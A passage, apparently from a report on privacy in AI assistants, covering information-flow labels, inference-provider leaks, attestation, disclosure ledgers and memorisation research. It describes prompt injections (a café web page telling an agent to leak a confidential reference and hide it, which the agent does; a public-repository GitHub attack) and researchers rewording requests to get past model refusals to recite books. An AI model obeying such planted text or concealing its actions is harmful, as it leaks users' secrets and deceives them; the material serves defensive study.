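Tools and agents need a common way to exchange labels if the labels are to work across products. Microsoft has built prototypes on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The prototypes put labels in a field that MCP reserves for extra information, so software that doesn't understand the labels can ignore them. A label can cover all of a tool's result or a single part of it, such as the text of a message.

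Tools can also publish policies that return "allow", "deny" or "ask". In Microsoft's example for a Teams channel, the policy allows a message if the conversation is trusted. Otherwise it looks up the channel's members and allows the message if all of them may read it. If some may not, it prompts the user with a list of who would gain access. This policy stops outside text from causing a leak, but it doesn't stop leaks caused by the agent's own mistakes in a trusted conversation. If Alex's agent had treated both emails as trusted, the same policy would have let it send the sales figures to Marco. A clinic would need a policy that checks the readers every time, even when the conversation is trusted.

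Microsoft and GitHub added labels to GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to code repositories. The server labels material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. The labels address an attack that researchers demonstrated in 2025, in which someone posts a request in a public repository asking for information from a private one. Once an agent has read both, its conversation is labeled untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting in public. The scheme is simple to apply, but it would also label malicious text as trusted if an employee had copied it into a private repository.

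GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant for the command line, has an experimental setting that keeps a label for the conversation and checks it before running some of the GitHub MCP server's tools. The setting doesn't cover other MCP servers. Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a security module closer to FIDES. The module puts untrusted content in variables, offers an isolated model to read them, and either blocks a forbidden call or asks a person to review it. GitHub's agentic workflows, which run agents on repositories automatically, use similar labels.

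An agent could connect to the clinic's existing tools through a gateway that Microsoft has released as open-source software. Somebody would have to define the format of each tool's results, write a function that assigns the labels, and choose or write a policy. The software can also infer cautious labels from the basic descriptions that tools already publish, for example by treating everything that requires a login as private. This saves work, but it would give a patient's date of birth the same label as her therapy notes. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to add labels and policies to the protocol.

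## Recording disclosures so that users can check them

Labels and policies protect Mrs Lindqvist only if the software that enforces them is running. The clinic can inspect its own servers, but if it rents the machines that run its model from another company, every record the assistant reads goes to that company as part of a prompt. Many such companies offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. A customer usually has no way to check whether the company keeps that promise.

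### Two million planted secrets

In 2026 the security company Dragos tested these promises with canaries, which are unique fake secrets that expose a leak when somebody uses them. HD Moore, its chief research officer, published the results that November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, such as keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. If anyone used a link or a key, the team could tell which prompt it came from.

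The team found that attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models for other businesses. The earliest break-in was in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests included a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. In the other two cases, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention.

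Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest reseller, a seller could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. Some of the sellers who tried the planted credentials seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. Systems at a Chinese AI lab that Dragos didn't name opened the links in more than half the prompts sent to the lab's models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection.

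A link can be opened for reasons other than theft. The Chinese company MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of those links. It turned this off on the routes it had confirmed were affected, and says it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

Many of the prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model hosts. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three hosts and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and plans to run similar tests regularly.

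As with DeepSeek's exposed chat logs in 2025, no rule about the model's behaviour would have prevented these leaks, because the attackers and resellers read the prompts on the machines that ran the model or on the way to them. Intermediaries can also change the model's responses. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes an earlier study of 428 services that relay requests to models. Seventeen of them used a planted AWS key, and nine inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned.

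A canary detects only people who try to use it. Someone collecting medical records to blackmail patients has no reason to try an AWS key, so an unused key is weak evidence that nobody read the prompts. The clinic could plant an invented patient with her own email address and watch for messages to it, but it would be better if the company that owns the machines couldn't read the prompts at all.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

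A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the owner's administrators. Recent versions can protect a whole virtual machine and the graphics processor that runs the model. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service built to summarise people's messages without giving Meta access to them.

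The customer also needs evidence that a real environment, running the right software, is at the other end of the connection. Remote attestation provides it in four steps:

1. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a short digest of the software and its settings. Changing a single character produces a different digest.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that the machine's owner can't copy.
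3. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one.
4. If both checks succeed, it opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the environment, and sends the prompt.

A reseller on the route would then carry only encrypted text, and someone who had broken into the host computer couldn't read the environment's memory. But an attacker who found a flaw in the attested software could still read it. Customers also have to trust the chips and their manufacturers, even though the machines are in the provider's building. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, sees promise in using the technology to monitor AI, but says it isn't clear whether its security assumptions are acceptable.

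Attestation identifies the program that is running but does not show that the program keeps secrets. The hardware would also sign the measurement of a program that posted every prompt on a public website, so somebody has to read the code. The clinic's assistant also has to send emails, so it could not do its job in an environment that let nothing out.

### Tamper-evident logs

The clinic could accept that some data leaves if it had a reliable record of what left. A tamper-evident log is a record whose past entries nobody can change without readers being able to notice. It usually relies on a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of all the entries into one. For four records, with $h_i=H(r_i)$ as the digest of record $r_i$, the final digest is

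$$\text{root}=H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

Changing record 3 changes $h_3$, then the digest of the second pair, then the root. Anyone who kept the old root can detect the change. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies $h_4$ and the digest of the first pair, and the reader recomputes the root. A proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 digests. A transparency log lets outsiders check its entries in this way.

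The operator can still cheat by showing different logs to different people, which is called a split view, or by presenting an old version that was once valid. Readers can catch both by comparing roots with each other or with independent witnesses, but this depends on other people taking part.

### Confine or Declare

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) combines these techniques in a system called CORDE. Under its rule, "Confine or Declare", a user's data stays inside the protected environment unless a ledger has first recorded the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. In CORDE, "declare" therefore means to write a disclosure record for one message, whereas the clinic's five rules are a declaration made in advance.

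The model and the agent software run in one environment and the ledger in another. Suppose a receptionist asks the assistant to email the imaging centre:

1. Her request arrives wrapped in a type called UserValue, which carries her identity. The program can unwrap it only inside a special block of code, and everything that comes out of the block gets the same wrapping.
2. The model requests an email. The program submits its contents, recipient and reason to the ledger.
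3. The ledger stores the record and confirms. Only then does the program receive a DeclaredValue, which holds exactly what the ledger recorded.
4. The function that sends the email accepts nothing but a DeclaredValue. It checks the recipient and uses the value up, so one record can't cover two emails.
5. The centre's reply arrives as a new UserValue, and forwarding it would need a record of its own.

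The email goes out only if the ledger confirms. The wrapping also applies to fixed text that the program chose because of something in the request. The earlier message asking a transport firm to phone a patient, which contains no medical text but reveals that she is on dialysis, would therefore need a record. Before the program runs, a checker follows the code in each block, including the library functions it calls, and rejects any block that could write data to a file or network connection without a record.

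### Missing records and second ledgers

A company could try to hide a disclosure by deleting the record of it. So that users can detect this, CORDE's ledger numbers each user's records consecutively. When the receptionist asks for her records, her software sends a fresh random number. The ledger signs a reply containing that number and the position of her latest record, say 7. Her software then checks that it has received records 1 to 7, each with a valid signature.

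If the company has removed record 5, the user will see a gap in the numbering. If it replays an old reply from when she had only four records, the random number will be wrong. An altered record will fail the signature check.

A second, falsified log is harder to detect, because the company could run two ledgers with identical, genuine software, and both would pass attestation. The assistant would write to one, and the company would show the receptionist the other, which would be empty and have no gaps.

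CORDE prevents this with a signing key that each ledger generates and keeps inside its protected environment. Before the receptionist sends any data, her software checks which ledger key the assistant's environment is tied to. The environment can't switch to another key later, and her software accepts only records that trace back to the original one. The ledger also holds the key to her saved conversations and releases it only to verified copies of the assistant that write to the same ledger. Otherwise the company could reopen an old conversation in a copy that kept its records somewhere else.

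### A leak at a café

Shiina and colleagues demonstrate the system with a successful prompt injection. A user gives an agent a confidential support reference and tells it not to send the reference to external services. Later, the user asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains an instruction to open a verification link with the reference in the address and not to mention this step. The agent obeys, then answers that the café is open from 7 am to 7 pm.

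The answer doesn't show the leak, but the ledger contains the whole address, including the reference. The user finds the record and reports it to the provider with the reference blanked out. The provider then runs an investigating agent inside the protected environment, where it can read the saved conversation. The agent reports that the instruction came from the web page, not the user. The ledger also records this report before the provider receives it.

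The provider got its diagnosis without learning the secret, but this depended partly on luck. The investigating model blanked out the reference because it was instructed to. If it had included the reference by mistake, the disclosure would have been recorded but not prevented.

The reason recorded in the ledger for the request that leaked the secret was also uninformative, because "execute the model-selected external tool" would fit any tool call. To check records against its rules, a clinic would need the actual purpose, such as moving a scan, but a purpose stated by the model could be wrong.

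### Cost and coverage

Shiina and colleagues measured the delay CORDE adds on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran 723 tasks with and without CORDE, using the open model Qwen3-32B. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. Each task involved about 18.5 tool calls, and each record took about 43 milliseconds.

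The percentage is small partly because the tasks were slow. The records for a task took 0.8 seconds, which would be about 5% of a 15-second task. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks under either condition, so the test measures the overhead of recording much better than useful work. One ledger handled 877 records per second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

To check coverage, the researchers compared the ledger with what the simulated services had received. All 13,402 tool requests matched a record one to one, including the tool's name and arguments. The researchers also made the ledger fail on purpose and confirmed that the corresponding requests didn't go out. These results are good evidence that the software works as designed, but not a formal proof. Users still have to trust several components that the checker doesn't examine, including the program that runs the model.

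### What a record can't do

CORDE didn't stop the café leak. A record made in time is most useful when the user can undo the damage, for example by replacing a leaked password or support reference, but nobody can replace Mrs Lindqvist's diagnosis. Shiina and colleagues regard systems that block disclosures, such as FIDES and CaMeL, as complements to CORDE, and the clinic would need both kinds of system.

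The design assumes that a provider won't do anything that leaves visible evidence, which is plausible only if somebody looks at the evidence. At 18 tool calls per task, the clinic's staff won't read every record, but they could check a random sample. If they read 5% of the records and a fault has caused improper disclosures in 100 of them, they have about a 99.4% chance of finding at least one. If there is only one improper disclosure, they have a 5% chance of finding it.

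A reader can also see a leak in the record without recognising it. A dishonest provider could have the software record a text that only the provider can decrypt, or hide information in the choice of words. CORDE would preserve the exact message for later scrutiny, but it wouldn't expose the code. It also wouldn't flag the faint statistical traces that a secret in the prompt can leave in unrelated answers. It doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the timing of messages, and it can't control what the imaging centre does with a date of birth after receiving it.

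Two further problems are specific to places like the clinic. CORDE gives access to the user whose request produced the data, who in this case is the receptionist, so Mrs Lindqvist, whom the data is about, would have to ask the clinic. Rule 1 of the clinic's declaration also requires the clinic to delete its copy of a booking message after the appointment, but CORDE's software would report a deleted record as tampering. The clinic would need a version of the software that could erase a record's contents and leave a numbered placeholder.

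Records can also become unavailable. CORDE keeps copies of the ledger's protected state on several machines, but if too many fail at once, it can't recover. The user's software then reports an error, which looks the same whether the company had an accident or was hiding something.

### What Apple and OpenAI let out

Apple took a more restrictive approach with Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers send the answer to the user's device and delete the request. Apart from the answer, only predefined logs and metrics may leave the servers. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a transparency log, and a device sends requests only to servers that attest that they run software recorded in the log. Outside researchers can examine the published software. Shiina and colleagues suggest a similar public log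 for CORDE's measurements.

Because the system can release so few things, an outsider can check it by inspecting its software, and users don't have to read records of individual messages. The clinic's assistant couldn't work under that restriction because it has to write to patients, laboratories and insurers.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing limits a different disclosure, what the customer reveals to the AI company. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some misuse becomes visible only across several conversations, which a company can't compare if it stores nothing. The new system keeps the content on the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted on OpenAI's with keys that the customer controls. Software reviews related conversations together. If it detects a risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert but not the conversation.

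Customers get the full alert and can investigate it in their own systems. If they want to appeal, they can choose to share the relevant content. The one exception to zero retention is that OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

Customers can't confirm from the alerts alone that OpenAI receives nothing else. They would need attestation or some other check on the software that sends the alerts. OpenAI is starting to use attestation in a separate service, Private Inference, which processes prompts in attested environments. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of business customers was testing the service in late November 2026.

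An alert with a fixed format still carries some information about the conversations behind it. Suppose each alert gives one of eight categories and one of four severity levels. Each review then has 33 possible outcomes, including "no alert", and can reveal about five bits. A hundred reviews of the same customer could reveal up to about 500 bits, though the figure would be far lower if nearly all of them ended in "no alert". Shiina and colleagues describe this cumulative disclosure as an open issue. A ledger like CORDE's would let the customer see every signal and add up how much they reveal, but it wouldn't limit the total.

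## Defining and measuring memorised training data

The clinic fine-tuned its assistant's model on ten years of notes. It can log every message the assistant sends and still not know what the model memorised, and nobody can find Mrs Lindqvist's notes by inspecting the weights. Researchers therefore test for memorisation from outside, mostly through extraction, which means recovering training text from a model's outputs. They disagree about what should count as memorisation, and their tests can produce very different results for the same model and text.

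### Completing a training document

The most common test gives the model the start of a training document and checks whether it continues with the rest, word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a text "extractable with k tokens of context" if it follows some k-token opening in the training data and the model reproduces it word for word when prompted with that opening. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

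Later papers usually call this discoverable extraction. They typically use a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation, with greedy decoding, which means the software always picks the most likely next token. To write the prompt, the tester needs the training text, which an outsider usually doesn't have. But clinic notes often start with a standard header, so someone who knows Mrs Lindqvist's name and date of birth could probably guess the opening of hers.

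Carlini and colleagues measured three things that raise memorisation, using the GPT-Neo models and the 800-gigabyte text collection that trained them:

- **Model size:** a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test passages.
- **Repetition:** models reproduced a passage more often the more copies the training data contained. They rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but it did happen.
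- **Prompt length:** the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token opening and 65% after a 450-token one.

All three effects were roughly log-linear, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Doubling model size adds about 6 percentage points. These percentages are much higher than for typical training text because the test set deliberately included many repeated passages. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

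In a working assistant, the prompt also contains other material, such as retrieved records. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three open models by putting a related or unrelated document in front of 50,000 openings. The extra text mostly affected passages that were already close to the threshold for extraction. It prevented the extraction of more of these passages than it enabled, but strongly memorised passages usually stayed extractable. The clinic therefore can't rely on the records in a prompt to stop the model from revealing old notes it has memorised.

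### Counting attempts

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it gives the same answer every time, but most assistants pick tokens at random, and a user can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates how likely a passage is to appear over several attempts. If the probability of producing a passage, $p_z$, is 1% per attempt, the passage has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 299. Greedy decoding may never produce it, because it picks a wrong token at any position where the correct one is only the second most likely.

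Hayes and colleagues found a passage that Pythia 12B could reproduce with random sampling but not with greedy decoding. The model ranked the correct token first at each of the first 36 positions of the continuation, but second at the next. Greedy decoding therefore chose a wrong token there, and the rest of its output diverged from the original. Random sampling reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

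The tester can calculate $p_z$ from one run of the model over the known passage by multiplying the probabilities of each token, without generating hundreds of answers. For a 50-token continuation, even a 1% chance is high, since it requires an average probability of about 91% per token.

Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 training examples in the Enron email dataset from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from a user who tries only a few times. With Pythia 2.8B, a user would need about 170 attempts per example to be 99.9% sure of recovering as large a share as greedy decoding does.

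The number of attempts that matters depends on the information. An attacker who gets twenty different phone numbers for Mrs Lindqvist can ring them all, so one correct answer among many wrong ones may still be useful.

### Passages that a model almost knows

*LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) measures how close a model comes to reproducing a passage. The measure is k, the number of tokens in an n-token continuation that are not the model's first choice. If k is zero, greedy decoding reproduces the continuation. If k is one, correcting a single token is enough to recover the rest.

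They found that about 90% of training sequences were only partially memorised in this sense. The definition covers a continuation with one wrong token as well as one with ten, so the figure doesn't mean that the models had nearly memorised 90% of their training data.

Membership decoding extracts memorised text by comparing the model's probabilities with a reference model's at each step and favouring tokens to which the first model gives unusually high probability. It recovered some ten-token continuations with one or two wrong tokens that greedy decoding had missed. It needs token probabilities, which some services provide only for the top 20 candidates. That limit gives little protection, because the correct token was often among the top five or ten.

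### Training with and without a document

A model may reproduce a passage because thousands of documents contain it. If every clinic note ends with the same paragraph about consent, a model that can recite it reveals nothing about any patient. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, separate such cases by comparing models trained with and without a given document x:

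$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly. If models trained on a note correctly predict 80% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 45%, the note's score is the difference, 0.35. The consent paragraph scores close to zero because a model can learn it from any other note.

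Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets. Each model used a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300. Unusual text, such as tables, passages in capitals and documents in several languages, had the highest memorisation scores. News reports of specific events also scored fairly high. A stock-market notice based on a common template scored only 0.04.

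This measure comes closest to what the clinic wants to know, which is how much the model learned from one person's records, but it removes only one document at a time. If forty of Mrs Lindqvist's notes mention dialysis, removing any one of them changes little, so each may score low even though the model has learned her treatment. The clinic would have to remove all of a patient's notes together. Training hundreds of models is also far too expensive for a large language model.

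### Exposure

A less demanding approach is to plant a secret, called a canary, in the training data and see whether the model learns it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced exposure, a score for how strongly a model favours the canary over other secrets that the tester could have planted.

The clinic could add a note about an invented patient with a random four-digit PIN to its training data. After the fine-tuning, it would put each of the 10,000 possible PINs into the same sentence and rank them by the probability the model gives them. If the real PIN has rank r, then

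$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 10{,}000-\log_2 r$$

| Rank of the planted PIN | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 12.3 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

If the model learned nothing about the PIN, the PIN's rank is random and its median exposure is 1. An exposure of 10 or more would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries.

Even when the PIN ranks first, the model may not output it. In one of Carlini and Liu's experiments, a planted nine-digit number ranked first among a billion candidates. But the number started with 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who let the model complete the sentence would have got something else.

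Exposure also depends heavily on how the tester plants the canary. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions, and added canaries with four-digit codes. The learning rate in the table is the size of each adjustment to the weights. Some training runs keep it constant and others reduce it over time.

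| How the canary appeared in training | Median exposure |
|---|---|
| 4 times, all canaries repeated equally | 3.36 |
| 4 times, canaries repeated different numbers of times | 13.29 |
| 8 times in the first fifth, constant learning rate | 3.68 |
| 8 times in the last fifth, constant learning rate | 13.29 |
| 8 times in the first fifth, falling learning rate | 8.76 |
| 8 times in the last fifth, falling learning rate | 1.32 |
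| 64 times, code visible in the input | Below 1.2 |
| 16 times, code blanked out in the input | 13.29 |

The last two rows are the most useful for the clinic. Every training example paired an input with a model answer that contained the code. The model learned to copy the code when the input also contained it, but when the input left it out, the model could predict the code only by associating it with that customer.

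The clinic's own fine-tuning could have the same problem. Suppose the inputs were doctors' rough notes and the answers were finished letters. If somebody blanked out patients' phone numbers in the notes but left them in the letters, this attempt to protect patients may well have made the model memorise the numbers. A canary whose code appeared in both the notes and the letters would have missed this, so the clinic needs canaries that appear in the same ways as its real data. Auditors of differentially private training also have to choose what kind of canary to use.

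### Ruling out predictable text

A model can also reproduce text that it never saw in training. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, July 2026) starts with an extreme case, where the prompt contains a sentence and tells the model to repeat it. The model did this equally well for training text and new text, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had memorised the sentence.

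Another method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given quotation. It found such prompts on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

Cooper and colleagues argue that reproducing training text is evidence of memorisation only if the model reproduces that text more readily than comparable text it was not trained on. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its cut-off and 5,000 from articles dated 2024. With ten-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the rate expected from predictability alone was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be false positives. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which makes longer matches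 much rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

This is a reason to be cautious about membership decoding, which Chen and Shokri tested on ten-token continuations. They used different models and texts, so the same false-positive rate may not apply.

To judge a single passage, Cooper and colleagues compare its score with those of N control passages that the model didn't train on:

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

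The clinic could compare Mrs Lindqvist's old note with 99 notes that the same doctors wrote after the fine-tuning. If none of them scores as high as hers, $\hat{p}$ is 1/100. If the clinic counts this result as evidence of memorisation, its false-positive rate is 1%, so about ten of every 1,000 notes that left no trace in the model would be wrongly flagged as memorised.

The control notes must not contain text from the training data. If doctors copy paragraphs from one visit's note to the next, even a recent note may contain some. That would raise the threshold, so the test would miss some memorisation, but it wouldn't produce false alarms. A note that scores below the threshold may still be stored in the model's weights, since another prompt might bring it out.

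### Memorised but out of reach

Cooper and Swanberg's team also compared whole books with newer books by the same authors, using the highest passage score in the newer book as the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token continuations, the thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of another novel, *Killer Instinct*. Each threshold depends on one comparison book and has no known error rate. However, most of the text counted as memorised still met the thresholds when the researchers made them 100,000 times stricter.

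Someone would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with probability $10^{-21}$. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the comparison and could almost certainly be produced within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies falls to 12.3%.

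I think this is the right distinction for a disclosure declaration. Even if nobody has extracted patient information from its model, the clinic can't honestly state that the model contains none, but it could state how many extraction attempts it tested.

### Membership inference

Membership inference asks only whether an example was in the training data, which for the clinic's notes would reveal who had been a patient.

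Models usually predict their training examples better than similar new text, so a simple test of whether a model was trained on an example checks how well the model predicts it. But some text is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it. More reliable tests compare the model with many reference models, some trained with the example and some without it. As Chen and Shokri point out, this takes a lot of computation for language models. Tests that need less computation use only signals from the model itself, such as the probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage.

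It's hard to measure how well membership inference tests work on large models. Researchers need examples known to be in the training data and comparable ones known not to be, but few developers publish their training data. If researchers use newer text as the second group, a test can appear to work when it is only detecting recent names and events. Near-copies also make the two groups harder to separate. If the training data contains a passage with one comma missing, the model has effectively been trained on the original, even though an exact search would classify the original as new. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) note in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* that the reliability of membership inference on language models is still debated.

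The high scores that Jayaraman and colleagues reported for separate adapters don't settle the question, because the researchers had divided the data themselves and so knew what each adapter was trained on.

Even a fairly good test can provide weak evidence about an individual. Suppose the clinic has 5,000 patients in a town of 100,000, and a test flags 60% of the patients and 10% of everybody else. It flags 3,000 patients and 9,500 other people, so someone it flags has only a 24% chance of being a patient. This is still nearly five times the 5% chance for a random resident, which might be enough to interest an insurer.

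### Whole books

Early extraction studies recovered short passages. By 2021, researchers had found about 600 memorised examples in GPT-2. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models such as ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*.

A model can memorise nearly all of one work even if its average memorisation rate is low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from its book collection,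 but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

At a stricter threshold of 50%, passages covering 43% of the first Harry Potter book could be extracted from the same model, compared with 0.12% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Most models had memorised little of most books, and for Pythia 12B, which was trained on the same collection, the Harry Potter figure was 0.08%.

Longer openings also made more text extractable. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, extractable passages covered about 12.5% of the book with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token ones. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter book and let it continue from its own output, it produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages.

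A check of the method on books published in 2025, after the model was trained, found no passages near the threshold apart from copyright notices and popular quotations.

Commercial assistants have safeguards against reciting books, but these don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four assistants a short opening from a book, asked for an exact continuation and then repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get past a refusal by using altered versions of the request.

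The score is the share of the book that appears in long, nearly exact stretches of the output. In the best runs for the first Harry Potter book, it was 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, which stopped after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the scores don't rank them fairly. Most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and all four models are now old. The results still show that a model can refuse to reproduce a book while its weights contain nearly all of it.

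How much a model memorises of a famous novel, which has many copies and quotations online, is a poor guide to how much it memorises of one patient's notes. But the clinic fine-tuned its model on a small dataset, and its notes may repeat the same facts for years, both of which could make memorisation more likely.

### What models reproduce without an attack

These studies tried to extract as much training text as possible. In June 2026, Barmina's team asked how much of its training text a model reproduces when nobody is trying to extract any. They used three open models with public training data: Comma, a Danish model developed from it, and OLMo 3 32B. As an attack, they prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of training documents. For comparison, they used sentences that weren't in the training data, a single common word, or no prompt.

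They compare the two kinds of test with

$$\text{propensity}=\frac{f_{\text{ordinary}}}{f_{\text{ordinary}}+f_{\text{attack}}}$$

Here f is the amount of training text reproduced in each test. A score of 0.5 means the model reproduces as much text with the attack as without it.

Overlap with training documents was between 4 and 57 times higher under attack, when the prompt was the start of a real training document, than when the models were prompted with ordinary sentences. With no prompt, however, the models reproduced at least as much as under attack in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. For OLMo 3, the overlap was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 under attack, which gives a propensity of about 0.74.

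Most of the unprompted text was harmless material with many copies, such as software licences and templates. The clinic's model might similarly reproduce a consent form. Barmina and colleagues tested models that continue text, not assistants trained for conversation, and their prompts weren't a sample of real users' questions. They also warn that a model with a low propensity score could still reproduce a particular document.

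### Whether the weights contain a work

The choice of measure may affect whether a model is legal. If its weights contain a copy of a book in the legal sense, everyone who downloads the model makes another copy, even if nobody asks for the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* notes that US damages can reach $150,000 per work and that courts could order the destruction of an infringing model. Cooper and Lemley's team also think memorisation varies too much between books for authors to bring such claims as a class action.

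Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court found that ChatGPT both contained copies of song lyrics and reproduced them in its answers. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The German decision was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

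Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, write that US courts haven't yet decided whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised, though courts have rejected claims that training on a work is enough to make the model itself infringing. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach, in which a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think this is the most likely reading of current law but find it unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley discloses that he has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) Under this approach, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that someone could extract within 100,000 attempts would matter more than the 68.5% in the weights, and a court might well decide that extraction requiring 100,000 attempts isn't straightforward.

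Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on European data protection law, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A test with greedy decoding can't establish this. It would pass a model that reveals a person's diagnosis in one answer out of a hundred, even though a neighbour could easily ask a hundred times.

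## Reducing memorisation through data cleaning and training changes

The clinic could make memorisation less likely by cleaning its notes before fine-tuning, or by changing how the model learns from them. Several such methods have worked well in tests, but none sets a mathematical limit on what the model can reveal.

### Removing repeated text

Because repetition increases memorisation, developers usually start with deduplication, which deletes the extra copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, 2022) found that language models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

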